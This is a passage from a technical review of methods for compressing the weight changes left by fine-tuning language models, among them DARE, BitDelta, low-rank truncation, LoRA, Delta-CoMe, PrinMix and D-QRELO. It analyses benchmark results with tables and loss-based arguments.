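| Abel 7B | 58.32 | 37.30 | 47.20 | 0.00 | 20.20 |
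| MetaMath 7B | 65.50 | 58.22 | 59.05 | 0.00 | 34.87 |
| WizardMath 7B | 54.90 | 47.10 | 49.81 | 0.00 | 35.63 |
| MetaMath-Qwen2 0.5B | 42.00 | 0.00 | 30.70 | 0.00 | 19.17 |

The scores of zero show that DARE can destroy abilities the base model already had, since Llama 2 7B, the base of the first three models, scores about 13.6. Tuning a single number, the rescaling factor, undid much of the damage. At a 99% drop rate, the tuned factor retained about 53% of WizardMath's gain over the base score, 41% of MetaMath's and 15% of Abel's, although all three models learned school arithmetic from the same base.

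The training method also affects how many changes developers can drop. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on the grammar task in the ordinary way and again with a penalty that kept the weights close to their starting values. When they dropped 99% of the changes and rescaled the rest by the standard factor, the ordinary version's score fell from 56.24 to 4.25, and the penalized version's from 59.27 to 57.24. Both versions had the same base model and task, so the gap reflects how training distributed the changes among the weights, not how much the task required the model to learn.

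### Dropping entries and the training loss

Tang and colleagues approach the question through the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce. The gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. Adding a small amount e_i to each weight changes the loss by roughly the sum of e_i · g_i, where g_i is the slope for that weight.

DARE adds −Δ_i to each weight whose change it drops and p/(1 − p) · Δ_i to each survivor. Let T be the sum of Δ_i · g_i over the whole model. With billions of random draws, the dropped entries carry a share of T close to p and the survivors a share close to 1 − p, so

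$$\text{change in loss} \approx \frac{p}{1-p}(1-p)\,T - p\,T = 0$$

On this account, dropping works because the choice of entries is unrelated to the product of delta and gradient. Tang and colleagues tested this on GSM8K by multiplying one group of entries by a number k and adjusting the rest to compensate. Scores stayed between 75 and 77 when the groups were random, and between 74 and 77 when entries were grouped by whether fine-tuning had raised or lowered the weight. When entries were grouped by the sign of the product, shrinking one group by a tenth (k = 0.9) cut the score to 26.76, which is more harm than deleting 90% of the delta at random often does. The other five values of k left the score at or near zero.

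The test doesn't fully support the formula, though. Grouping by the product should lower the loss when k is above 1, yet at k = 1.1 the score was 0.15. The edits were probably so large that the slope changed along the way. Tang and colleagues try to allow for this by sampling the slope at several points along an edit, but in arguing for random dropping they still take an average and leave out the noise, as the original proof did.

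Curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, brings the noise back in. If h_i is the curvature for weight i, random dropping should raise the loss on average by about

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i h_i\,\Delta_i^2$$

Doubling every entry of the delta would quadruple this damage. That fits Yu and colleagues' finding that DARE works when most changes are below about 0.002 and fails for the much larger changes that continued pretraining produces.

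Tang and colleagues apply the same analysis to BitDelta, which replaces the size of each change with the average size. The resulting errors cancel when added up, but may not once each is multiplied by its slope. The estimated loss on GSM8K rose, consistent with BitDelta's lower score there. DARE's errors are much larger than BitDelta's, but they are random, whereas BitDelta's depend on the delta itself. At a 95% drop rate, DARE's expected squared error in the weights is 19 times the squared size of the delta. Even so, *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* reports a score of 36.62 for WizardMath 7B with DARE at that rate, almost the same as the 36.54 with BitDelta.

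### Does fine-tuning only unlock abilities?

Yu and colleagues claim that fine-tuning mainly unlocks existing abilities. In a further experiment, they randomly dropped some of the fine-tuned models' full weights instead of just the deltas. Dropping only 10% of the weights cut WizardLM 13B's score on AlpacaEval from 67.20 to 8.56 and WizardMath 13B's score on GSM8K from 64.22 to 0.38. The same models could lose most of their deltas without a comparable drop in score, which Yu and colleagues take as confirmation of their claim.

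Dropping 10% of the full weights disturbs the model much more than dropping 90% of the delta. Deng and colleagues measured an average change of 0.0004 per weight in WizardMath 7B, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 0.0005. Dropping 90% of that delta and rescaling the rest adds noise three times as large, or about 0.0015 per weight. The full weights are much bigger. In a matrix with 4,096 inputs, weights of roughly 1/√4,096, or 0.016, keep the outputs on the same scale as the inputs. Dropping 10% of them and rescaling the rest adds noise a third of their size, or about 0.005 per weight. The squared size of this noise is about twelve times that of the noise from dropping 90% of the delta.

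A fair comparison requires equal disturbances, which by the same estimate means dropping about 99% of the delta. Deng and colleagues found that WizardMath 7B scored zero on GSM8K at that rate with the standard factor. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the size of the disturbance can explain most of the contrast between deltas and full weights, even if both hold the same kind of information.

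A matched comparison also wouldn't show where an ability came from. If thousands of small changes push an output in the same direction, a random tenth of them, scaled up to compensate, will have nearly the same effect. This holds whether the changes activate an ability the base model already had or supply part of one it lacked. A tenth of the delta also still has a lot of capacity, since it amounts to about 650 million changed weights in a model the size of Llama 2 7B.

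## Is the change confined to a few directions?

BitDelta and DARE treat each entry of the delta separately. Low-rank truncation instead approximates a whole matrix using patterns that its rows and columns share. If fine-tuning changed a matrix in only a few such patterns, a few lists of numbers can replace millions of entries.

### Singular values and truncation

Suppose fine-tuning changed a matrix of four rows and four columns by these amounts, in thousandths:

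$$\begin{pmatrix}3&3&1&1\\3&3&1&1\\1&1&3&3\\1&1&3&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2&2&2\\2&2&2&2\\2&2&2&2\\2&2&2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&1&1\\-1&-1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each matrix on the right is a single column multiplied by a single row. The first uses only the sum of the four inputs and changes all four outputs by the same amount. The second uses the difference between the first two inputs and the last two, and changes the two halves of the output in opposite ways. Each matrix therefore links one input direction to one output direction.

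The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix like this, into parts whose directions are perpendicular to one another:

$$\Delta = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$$

Here v is an input direction, u is an output direction, and the singular value σ is the size of the part, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In the example the singular values are 8 and 4. The rank of a matrix is the number of singular values above zero, so the example has rank two.

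Low-rank truncation keeps the r largest parts and discards the rest. No other matrix of rank r comes closer to the original in squared error, and the share of the squared size that it loses is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\sum_{i>r}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

Keeping only the first part of the example replaces every entry with 2 and loses 16/80, or 20%.

For a matrix of n rows and m columns, each part needs one list of n numbers and one of m, so rank r takes r(n + m) numbers instead of nm. In a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns, rank 128 takes about one million numbers instead of 17 million. This is exactly 1/16 of the original size, the same as storing one bit per weight instead of 16. At rank 2,048 or above, truncation saves nothing.

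Truncation does badly on a matrix with no shared patterns. If the entries are independent random noise, the 128 largest of 4,096 parts hold only about 11% of the squared size, so keeping only those parts loses 89%. Storing each entry's sign and one scale for the whole matrix takes up the same space and loses 36%.

### Two claims about rank

People who call fine-tuning "low-rank" may mean that the weight change from training is nearly low-rank, so truncating it does little harm. Or they may mean that some low-rank change would suffice, whether or not ordinary training produces it. The second claim can be true while the first is false, because very different weight changes can give a model the same behaviour.

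### The delta that training produced

Liu and colleagues tested truncation on Llama 2 7B Chat as an alternative to BitDelta. On MT-Bench, the model scored 4.73 at rank 16 and 5.68 at rank 128, compared with 6.56 uncompressed. On GSM8K, the rank-16 version scored 7.13, well below the base model's 13.57, while the rank-128 version scored 17.82 and so recovered 46% of the gain from chat training. Tuning the truncated deltas raised the MT-Bench scores slightly, to 4.99 and 5.85, but lowered the GSM8K scores to 5.05 and 11.83.

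Before any tuning, however, rank 128 was not clearly worse than signs. It kept 78% of the TruthfulQA gain, compared with 34% for signs with untuned scales, and trailed signs by only five percentage points on GSM8K retention. It also took about a fifth less space, because many of the model's matrices aren't square. Most of BitDelta's lead on these two tests comes from scale distillation.

Liu and colleagues also plotted the share of one Vicuna 7B delta matrix's squared size that comes from its largest singular values. In a low-rank matrix, that share would reach nearly 100% after a few directions. They describe the Vicuna delta as fairly high-rank and say this makes it difficult to truncate.

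*Delta-CoMe* starts from the observation that the singular values of deltas have a long tail, with a few large values followed by many small ones. An engineer with a fixed storage budget can store a few directions precisely or many roughly. The table shows how this choice affected WizardMath 7B at a compression ratio of 1/16. The uncompressed model scored 55.2 on GSM8K, and its base model scored 11.0. The values in the middle column are calculated from the storage budget for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

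| Bits per stored number | Directions kept | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 43.3 |
| 8 | 256 | 47.8 |
| 4 | 512 | 51.6 |
| 3 | 682 | 51.8 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 50.6 |
| 8, 3 and 2 mixed | 1,002 | 53.6 |

Rounding the numbers to three bits made each direction less accurate, but it made room for more than 500 extra directions and raised the score by 8.5 points. Those extra directions must carry part of what the model learned. The best arrangement used eight bits per number for the two largest directions, three for the next 32 and two for the others it kept. It dropped about three-quarters of the 4,096 directions.

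Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Principled SVD-based Delta Compression via Quantization Error Minimization*, worked out why larger singular values deserve more bits. Rounding a direction's numbers adds an error to the layer's output of roughly

$$\text{error}_i \approx \sigma_i^2 \times \text{(rounding error of direction } i\text{)}$$

They found that the rounding error at a given number of bits hardly varies between directions, whereas the squared singular value, σ², falls steeply from one direction to the next. One more bit halves the rounding step, which cuts the squared error to about a quarter. A direction with twice the singular value of another should therefore get about one more bit.

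PrinMix uses an optimisation program to allocate bits to each direction. The method measures the errors on 128 passages of web text, then chooses how many bits each direction gets, possibly zero, to make the total error as small as the budget allows. Compressing a model with seven billion weights took 1.1 hours on one GPU.

The next table gives retention at a ratio of 1/16. The first four rows come from *Delta-CoMe* and the others from Xiong and colleagues. The R1-distilled models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on worked solutions from its reasoning model R1. AIME 2024 and MATH-500 are sets of competition mathematics problems.

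| Fine-tuned model | Test | Gain (points) | Truncation | Signs | Delta-CoMe | PrinMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath 7B | GSM8K | 44.2 | 73% | 78% | 96% | – |
| Magicoder 7B | HumanEval | 32.3 | 57% | 59% | 89% | – |
| OpenChat 3.5 | GSM8K | 24.9 | −7% | 73% | 91% | – |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 33.7 | 70% | 68% | 96% | – |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | AIME 2024 | 23.3 | −15% | −72% | 57% | 86% |
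| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | AIME 2024 | 36.7 | 9% | 54% | 58% | 76% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 14B | MATH-500 | 11.0 | −175% | 58% | 1% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B Instruct | MATH-500 | 9.6 | −115% | 6% | 44% | 74% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so PrinMix's lead over Delta-CoMe on the 7B model amounts to two problems. On MATH-500, signs did better than either mixed method for the 14B model, contrary to the general pattern.

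Plain truncation left four of these scores below the base model's. Training adjusts all the directions of a delta together, and the largest may work properly only with the smaller ones that truncation removes. The first claim is therefore false for these models, at least at the ranks that would make truncation worthwhile. The singular values of their deltas are far from uniform, but behaviour depends on hundreds of directions in each matrix.

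### A low-rank delta that would do the job

The second claim goes back to work on intrinsic dimension. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Aghajanyan, Gupta and Zettlemoyer asked how few adjustable numbers fine-tuning needs. They froze all D weights of the base model and trained only a short list z of d numbers, which a fixed random matrix P spreads over the whole model:

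$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + P z$$

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of trainable parameters, d, that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. RoBERTa needed only 200 on a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

The 90% threshold is generous because it is a share of the whole score, not of the gain from fine-tuning. Also, a weight change with few adjustable numbers does not necessarily have a low rank, because the random matrix spreads each number over all the entries and therefore all the directions.

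Hu and colleagues took the further step in 2021. As Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, recount, the finding led them to hypothesize that low-rank solutions exist, and they built LoRA to train one directly:

$$W = W_{\text{base}} + \frac{a}{r}\,BA$$

B has n rows and r columns, A has r rows and m columns, and a is a constant that sets the strength of the update. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged base model. The update's rank can't exceed r, but its directions are learned during training, whereas truncation takes them from a delta that already exists.

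Shuttleworth and colleagues provide a case in which the two claims come apart on one task. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They measured the delta's effective rank, which converts each singular value into a share p_i of their sum and computes

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

A matrix with ten equal singular values and no others has an effective rank of 10. The weight changes from full fine-tuning had effective ranks consistently above 400, out of a maximum of 768. Yet LoRA at rank 1, which changes each matrix in only one direction, reached 86.8% accuracy, against 87.5% for full fine-tuning. Across six classification tasks, it came within about one point of full fine-tuning on five and fell three points short on the sixth. Full fine-tuning therefore spread its changes over hundreds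 of directions even though one per matrix was nearly enough. Some of that spread may have no effect on behaviour, because effective rank gives weight to very small singular values.

### How far LoRA matches full fine-tuning

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics, which are harder for a language model than sorting sentences into two or three categories. It uses Llama 2 7B and LoRA ranks of 16, 64 and 256. The training sets ranged from instruction data, including about 110,000 programming examples, to 20 billion tokens of code. Liu and colleagues note that LoRA did significantly worse than full fine-tuning in both subjects.

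LoRA also did less damage to other abilities, measured by the average score on three tests of science and everyday reasoning unrelated to the training. After instruction training on code, the average was 41.4% with full fine-tuning and 50.9% with LoRA at rank 64. In mathematics, the model forgot nearly as much with LoRA at rank 256 (56.7%) as with full fine-tuning (55.9%). A low rank therefore limits how far the model moves from its base, so it learns less and forgets less.

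Full fine-tuning and LoRA change the weights differently even when they reach equal accuracy. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared the singular vectors with the largest singular values (the u and v directions) in each fine-tuned matrix with those in the base matrix. Full fine-tuning nearly always kept the old directions and adjusted them slightly. LoRA added strong new directions unlike any in the base model, which they call intruder dimensions.

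They then weakened the strongest intruder in each matrix of a model trained on mathematics at rank 256. Reducing it to 30% of its size lowered test accuracy by only 0.1% and undid a third of the forgetting. A large singular value is therefore a poor guide to how much a direction matters for the task. When they trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, LoRA models forgot earlier tasks faster than fully fine-tuned ones. Whether a low-rank delta is enough depends on whether the model must also keep its earlier abilities.

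The amount of training data appears to explain much of the disagreement over LoRA. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that a large model holds about a terabit of weights, while post-training data amount to a gigabit or a megabit, so changing every weight to store them seems wasteful. The lab found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but falls behind once the data exceed LoRA's capacity. A replication, mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, also found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on a small dataset, using Qwen3-4B and 6,400 examples.

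LoRA can fall short even where a good low-rank delta exists, because rank isn't its only limit. The best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, is about ten times higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning. LoRA's performance also suffers more than full fine-tuning's when the model processes many examples per step. *LoRA Without Regret* attributes this to the difficulty of training two matrices that are multiplied together, and raising the rank does not fix it.

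### Truncation against LoRA

Three groups trained models with both LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same data, then compressed the full fine-tuning delta to about the size of the LoRA delta. Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on OpenMathInstruct-2, which contains millions of mathematics problems with solutions, and used a compression ratio of 1/8. *Delta-CoMe* reports training on 395,000 mathematics examples and 186,000 programming examples. Xiong and colleagues used DeepSeek's 7B base model for both subjects. These last two studies used a ratio of 1/16. The table shows average scores, with those for each group's own compression method in the last column. Li and colleagues' method combines signs with a low-rank correction.

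| Comparison | Base | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Truncation | Own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, mathematics | 4.0 | 75.1 | 62.1 | 51.8 | 71.1 |
| *Delta-CoMe*, mathematics | 7.0 | 42.0 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.6 |
| *Delta-CoMe*, programming | 14.1 | 44.1 | 24.7 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
| Xiong and colleagues, both | 22.2 | 42.0 | 35.5 | – | 40.8 |

Truncation kept about two-thirds of the gain in all three comparisons that included it. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, it kept 77% of the gain on GSM8K and 53% on the harder competition problems of MATH, while LoRA kept more than 80% on both.

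The most informative figure for the first claim is the 71.1, which is 94% of the gain. The grid of signs roughly covers every direction of the matrix, and the low-rank part then corrects the largest errors. Li and colleagues also tried the reverse order, starting from a truncated delta that scored 43.97 on GSM8K and doubling the storage. Using the extra space to keep more directions raised the score to 69.82, while using it to store the signs of the remainder raised it to 80.64. The many small directions therefore matter together, and a rough copy of them is enough.

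The evidence on the second claim is less direct, because a LoRA score measures only the result of one training run. In mathematics, LoRA beat truncation in both comparisons, so there were better low-rank deltas than the one truncation extracts. In programming, truncation beat LoRA. Since a truncated delta is also low-rank, a better solution of about the same size existed that LoRA training did not reach.

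The settings may have limited LoRA's performance. The *Delta-CoMe* experiment used a rank of 128 and set the constant a to 16, while Shuttleworth and colleagues recommend twice the rank, or 256. They found that high-rank LoRA with a small fixed constant collapses to a much lower effective rank. Li and colleagues set the constant equal to the rank, 512, but their count of 1.04 billion trained numbers fits an adapter on only six of the seven large matrices in each layer, which would leave about a quarter of the weights in the layers frozen.

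Xiong and colleagues give stronger evidence that a low-rank delta can come close to the full delta's performance. When they compressed their full delta further, to 1/64 of its original size, the model still averaged 38.4, keeping 82% of the gain and scoring higher than LoRA did with four times the storage. At that size, the compressed delta for a matrix of 4,096 rows and columns can hold at most 512 directions, even at one bit per number.

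The low-rank adapters in these experiments can still be large. The rank-512 adapter that Li and colleagues trained has more than a billion trainable parameters, and their full fine-tune still scored 13 points higher.

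## When does compression fail, and what does that reveal?

The same fine-tuned model may be easy or impossible to compress, depending on which earlier model serves as the base. Yu and colleagues found this in 2023 with WizardCoder 13B, a programming model built from Llama 2 in two steps. Meta first trained Llama 2 on another 500 billion tokens of code-related data to make Code Llama. WizardCoder's developers then fine-tuned Code Llama to follow programming instructions.

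WizardCoder's delta from Code Llama contains only the fine-tuning. When Jiang and colleagues dropped fifteen-sixteenths of that delta at random, WizardCoder's HumanEval score stayed at 64.02. Its delta from Llama 2 also contains the extra pretraining that produced Code Llama. When Yu and colleagues dropped 10% of that delta, the score fell from 63.41 to zero on HumanEval and from 55.4 to zero on MBPP, another programming test.

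This result supports the argument from compression less than it seems to, even though the model learned more in the stage whose changes are harder to compress. Dropping 10% of the entries leaves 90% of what the extra pretraining changed, and the squared error is only 11% of the delta's squared size. Keeping only the signs gives an error of 36% when the entries follow a normal distribution. The two deltas differ much more in size, with entries usually below 0.0002 when measured from Code Llama and often above 0.01 when measured from Llama 2.

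The next table compares this case with three in which the drop rate was much higher. The noise column is the typical change in a weight multiplied by √(p/(1 − p)), so its values are rough. The WizardMath scores come from Deng and colleagues.

| Model and base | Dropped | Squared error relative to the delta | Noise per weight | Uncompressed score | Score after dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder 13B from Code Llama | 94% | 1,500% | below 0.001 | 64.02 | 64.02 |
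| WizardMath 7B from Llama 2 | 95% | 1,900% | 0.002 | 54.90 | 47.10 |
| WizardMath 7B from Llama 2 | 99% | 9,900% | 0.005 | 54.90 | 0 |
| WizardCoder 13B from Llama 2 | 10% | 11% | 0.003 or more | 63.41 | 0 |

The absolute noise predicts which models fail, but the relative error does not, because the model with the smallest relative error scored zero. These models still worked with random noise of up to about 0.002 per weight and broke down somewhere between 0.002 and 0.005. WizardCoder's failure therefore shows that the model can't tolerate that much noise in its weights, and is only weak evidence about how much information the extra pretraining added.

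### Training on more data

Developers now post-train models much more heavily than they did in 2023. Li and colleagues report that the fine-tuned models in early compression papers mostly had a mean absolute weight change below 0.0008. They measured 0.002 to 0.004 in newer models such as Qwen3 and those trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

To test the effect of the amount of training, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B four times with the same settings, each time on a different amount of data from OpenMathInstruct-2.

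| Training examples | Mean absolute change | Mean singular value | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.00049 | 0.018 | 8.93 |
| 300,000 | 0.00105 | 0.055 | 9.35 |
| 5 million | 0.00149 | 0.097 | 9.62 |
| 14 million | 0.00215 | 0.127 | 9.84 |

With 140 times as many examples, the average weight moved 4.4 times as far. Older compression methods lost more accuracy as the deltas grew. The base model and the subject stayed the same, so neither can explain the decline. But more examples also mean more training steps and a more skilled model, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

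Li and colleagues take the rise in entropy as a sign that the deltas became more complex and richer in information. Entropy measures how unpredictable an entry's value is, and it depends on how finely the values are rounded. With fixed rounding steps, multiplying every entry by 4.4 raises the entropy by log₂ 4.4, or about 2.1 bits, without adding any new pattern. If the steps grow in proportion to the entries, the entropy doesn't change. The observed rise of 0.9 lies between these two results, so it can't show whether the deltas became more complex or just larger.

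*Breaking the Compression Ceiling* relies on the same link between size and entropy. It treats a layer's changes as normally distributed with standard deviation σ, which gives an entropy of

$$H = \log\sigma + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

It concludes that layers with larger σ contain more information and should keep more of their entries. By this formula, doubling every change adds one bit per weight, although a file that stores only the signs and one scale would stay the same length.

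The singular values are better evidence that the deltas changed in structure. If the deltas had only grown larger, the mean singular value would have risen by the same factor as the mean absolute change, 4.4, but it rose by a factor of seven. Either the change spread across more directions, which makes truncation less accurate, or the entries became more uneven in size, which makes approximation by signs less accurate.

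### Correcting the signs

D-QRELO, the method that Li and colleagues designed for these larger deltas, begins with BitDelta's signs and untuned scale α, then calculates the error that they leave:

$$R = \Delta - \alpha\,\text{sign}(\Delta)$$

The second stage applies low-rank truncation to R, keeping its r largest parts, R_r. The compressed delta is the sum of the two:

$$\hat\Delta = \alpha\,\text{sign}(\Delta) + R_r$$

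For example, the four-by-four matrix used earlier to explain singular values has only 3s and 1s as entries, so every sign is positive and the average is 2. Subtracting 2 from each entry leaves a pattern of 1s and −1s that can be reproduced by multiplying a single column by a single row. The signs, the average and one direction are therefore enough to restore the whole matrix.

Real residuals are less regular, so the correction removes only part of the error. If the correction takes up as much space as the signs, the total compression ratio is 1/8. The method needs no example text or tuning.

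### Losses on five newer models

Li and colleagues tested the method on five heavily post-trained models: a mathematics model built on Llama 3.1 8B, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, a Qwen3 8B model trained on R1's solutions, and two general assistants from the Qwen3 family with 4 and 30 billion weights. The table gives the average share of the fine-tuning gain that each method lost. They list no base score for Qwen2-VL, and their averages can be reproduced only by counting that score as zero. The last column, calculated from their scores, excludes Qwen2-VL.

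| Method | Compression ratio | Loss, all five models | Loss, four text models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pruning | 1/8 | 86% | 87% |
| Keeping the largest entries | 1/8 | 53% | 51% |
| BitDelta | 1/16 | 56% | 65% |
| Truncation | 1/16 | 59% | 65% |
| Truncation | 1/8 | 36% | 40% |
| Delta-CoMe | 1/8 | 14% | 15% |
| D-QRELO | 1/8 | 6% | 7% |

BitDelta had half the storage of most of the others. At equal size, it did about as well as truncation.

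The comparison is probably also unfair to BitDelta because it appears to leave the method's scales untuned. BitDelta's scores match those of D-QRELO's first stage, which doesn't tune the scales, to the last digit on every test. On older models, scale distillation often turned a damaged model into a good copy. Xiong and colleagues, who describe BitDelta's scales as trainable, report a score of 82.8 on MATH-500 for the R1-distilled Qwen 14B model after BitDelta compression. Li and colleagues report 20.95 for the same model on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes. The two groups also generated answers with different settings, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of about 60 points.

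BitDelta can fail badly in the tests by Xiong and colleagues. After compression, the 7B R1-distilled model scored 1.4 on MATH-500, while its base model scored 70.6.

We can learn little about DARE from the random-pruning result. Li and colleagues don't mention rescaling the surviving entries, and most of the pruned models scored close to their bases, as expected when only an eighth of the change remains. Average retention on the four text models was also about one-eighth. If Li and colleagues had rescaled the entries, a typical delta in this group would have added noise of about 0.008 per weight, well above the level at which WizardMath broke down.

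D-QRELO's advantage comes from combining two kinds of approximation. Adding signs to a truncated delta, which helped on GSM8K, also helps across the five models, with an average loss of 9%. Starting with signs and then adding the low-rank part cut the loss to 6%. Li and colleagues didn't try adding a second grid of signs instead, which would also bring the ratio to 1/8. A second grid can also remove much of the error left by the first, so it's unclear how much of the improvement depends on the correction being low-rank.

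### Harder problems lose more

A compressed model can keep more of its gains on easy problems than on hard ones. After compression with D-QRELO, the R1-distilled Llama 8B model kept 88% of its gain on MATH but 54% on AIME 2024. Within MATH, Li and colleagues found that retention generally fell as the official difficulty level rose from 1 to 5, most clearly for this model. The R1-distilled Qwen models lost much less.

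*ImPart* (Yang, Li et al., 2025) gives an example with an older model and a different method. The method splits a delta into its singular directions, discards the 60% to 80% with the smallest singular values, and randomly drops numbers from the rest, dropping fewer where the singular value is larger. At a ratio of 1/32, WizardMath 13B kept 92% of its gain on GSM8K and 64% of its gain on MATH. Plain truncation kept 83% and 40%, and random dropping with rescaling kept 89% and 77%.

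Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, which may explain part of this pattern. If a compressed model gets each step right 98% of the time, it completes a ten-step solution correctly in 82% of cases but a fifty-step solution in only 36%. A small, constant error rate per step would look like a large loss of ability on hard problems. So a drop in the AIME score doesn't necessarily mean that compression removed knowledge that only hard problems require.

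### Model family, size and sensitive layers

Qwen models kept more of their gains than Llama models on every task that Li and colleagues compared. Training on R1's solutions raised AIME scores by similar amounts for two models with about eight billion weights each, 38 points for a Qwen3 model and 44 for a Llama model. D-QRELO kept 91% of the Qwen3 model's gain and 54% of the Llama model's. Li and colleagues suggest the cause could be the architecture, the pretraining or the fine-tuning settings, but their data can't distinguish between these.

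Within the Qwen family, increasing model size from 14 to 32 billion weights raised retention from 85% to 92% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but made almost no difference on AIME.

Li and colleagues looked for the sensitive parts of a model by compressing a quarter of its layers at a time and leaving the rest intact. For most models, compressing the first quarter did the most damage, while compressing later layers often did very little. However, Xiong and colleagues found that the error in each layer's output for Qwen2.5-Math 7B Instruct was about ten times larger in the last ten layers than in the first nine, under both sign compression and truncation. The two findings come from different sets of models. If both hold for the same models, early errors probably matter more because every later layer works on the distorted result.

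Normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the model, have few weights but were the most sensitive to compression for their size. Compressing them alone clearly lowered the scores of the R1-distilled Llama 8B model. A model of that design has about 270,000 normalization weights, so storing their changes exactly would take only about half a megabyte. Part of that model's unusually large drop in scores was therefore probably avoidable.

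### Does the size of the delta explain the losses?

Li and colleagues argue that older methods fail because larger deltas produce larger errors. Suppose two deltas differ only in size, with every singular value of the second c times larger. Truncating both to the same rank k gives squared errors related by

$$\sum_{i>k}(c\,\sigma_i)^2 = c^2\sum_{i>k}\sigma_i^2$$

This is correct, and the same holds for signs. But the squared size of the whole delta also grows by c², so compression still loses the same share of it. If the model's behaviour changed in proportion to its weights, the effect of fine-tuning would grow along with the error and retention would stay the same. Size alone therefore can't explain the loss.

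The bound that Deng and colleagues derived for random dropping leaves the same gap. It limits the absolute error in a layer's output. Doubling the delta doubles both this limit and the delta's contribution to the output, so the limit stays the same relative to that contribution.

The explanation can work if the model responds nonlinearly. Accuracy may hold until the disturbance to the weights reaches a certain size and then drop abruptly, as the table of random-dropping results suggests. In the Llama 3.1 8B experiment, the squared size of the weight changes grew about 19-fold from the smallest dataset to the largest. A compression method that always loses the same share of those changes would make a squared error about 19 times as large, while the gain in accuracy could not grow nearly as much because test scores are capped at 100%.

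Another possibility is that the larger deltas have a richer structure, so each method loses a bigger share of them. The faster growth of the singular values suggests this, as does a rough calculation for signs. The models that Li and colleagues tested have an average change of 0.0024 per weight. If the entries follow a normal distribution, compressing them to signs should leave an error of about 0.0018. WizardMath 7B kept about four-fifths of its gain with random noise slightly above that level, whereas the newer text models lost 65% of theirs under sign compression. The comparison is loose because errors from signs are not random and the newer tests are harder.

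*Breaking the Compression Ceiling* reports a related result from eight image-recognition models. After random dropping, deltas with a larger trace norm (the sum of the singular values) worked best when the remaining entries were scaled up less. In the linear formula for the best scale factor, multiplying a delta by c multiplies both the signal and the noise by c², so the delta's size cancels out. The result must therefore come from either nonlinearity or a difference in structure. We can't tell which from the trace norm, because it increases both when a delta grows and when it spreads over more directions.

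An experiment with the Llama 3.1 8B models could separate the two explanations without any further training:

1. Compress each model's delta and record the error, Δ̂ − Δ.
2. Add that error back to the uncompressed fine-tuned model at several strengths, from a tenth of its size to ten times its size.
3. Compare the models at points where the errors have the same absolute size.

If the model trained on 14 million examples and the one trained on 100,000 lose about the same share of their gains when their deltas are compressed to equal error, the size of the delta is the cause. If the model with more training loses a larger share, the delta's structure must matter too. The uncompressed models keep everything they learned, so the test would not confuse a weakened delta with a badly compressed one. Li and colleagues don't report such a test. The closest existing evidence comes from Deng and colleagues,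 who used a penalty to keep BERT's weight changes small and found that the model became far more tolerant of having changes dropped. But the penalty could also have altered the delta's structure.

### Older methods or compressibility itself?

Some of the strongest compression results of 2025 come from older types of model. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* rounds the entries of the weight change to four bits and drops 95% or 97% of them, giving ratios of 1/80 for 7B models and 1/133 for 13B models. The language models it compressed this far were WizardMath, WizardCoder and Llama 2 Chat, and their average scores were slightly above those of the uncompressed models. Yang and colleagues tested similar models, along with Llama 3 8B Instruct, and kept 71% of the average gain at 1/32, with the chat models losing the most. Neither paper reports results for a large language model trained to reason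 at length.

For reasoning models, the evidence at a ratio of 1/16 comes mainly from Xiong and colleagues. They found a median delta norm of 26.13 for the R1-distilled Qwen 7B model, compared with 4.02 for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B Instruct. BitDelta ruined the reasoning model, but their own method, PrinMix, kept 79% of its gain on MATH-500 at the same compressed size. Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, had an even larger median norm of 41.45. On GQA, which tests question answering about images, the uncompressed model scored 60.5 and PrinMix scored 52.4, while sign-based compression and truncation both scored zero.

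A large delta can therefore still be compressible, and the worst failures are specific to certain compression methods. D-QRELO at 1/8 is further evidence of this, since it kept 92% of the AIME gain for both the 14B and 32B R1-distilled Qwen models.

Compressibility still appears to decline with heavier training, though more gradually than the results for signs and truncation suggest. Li and colleagues note that their method has little advantage after training on small datasets, because simpler methods already work well. After heavy training, they needed two bits per weight to keep 93% of the gain on text tasks. The older models in *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* needed about a tenth as many bits to match their uncompressed scores, although no one has shown that its method would fail on newer models. On the R1-distilled Llama 8B model, Li and colleagues' method recovered only about half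 of the gain on AIME at two bits per weight, and Delta-CoMe recovered 13%.

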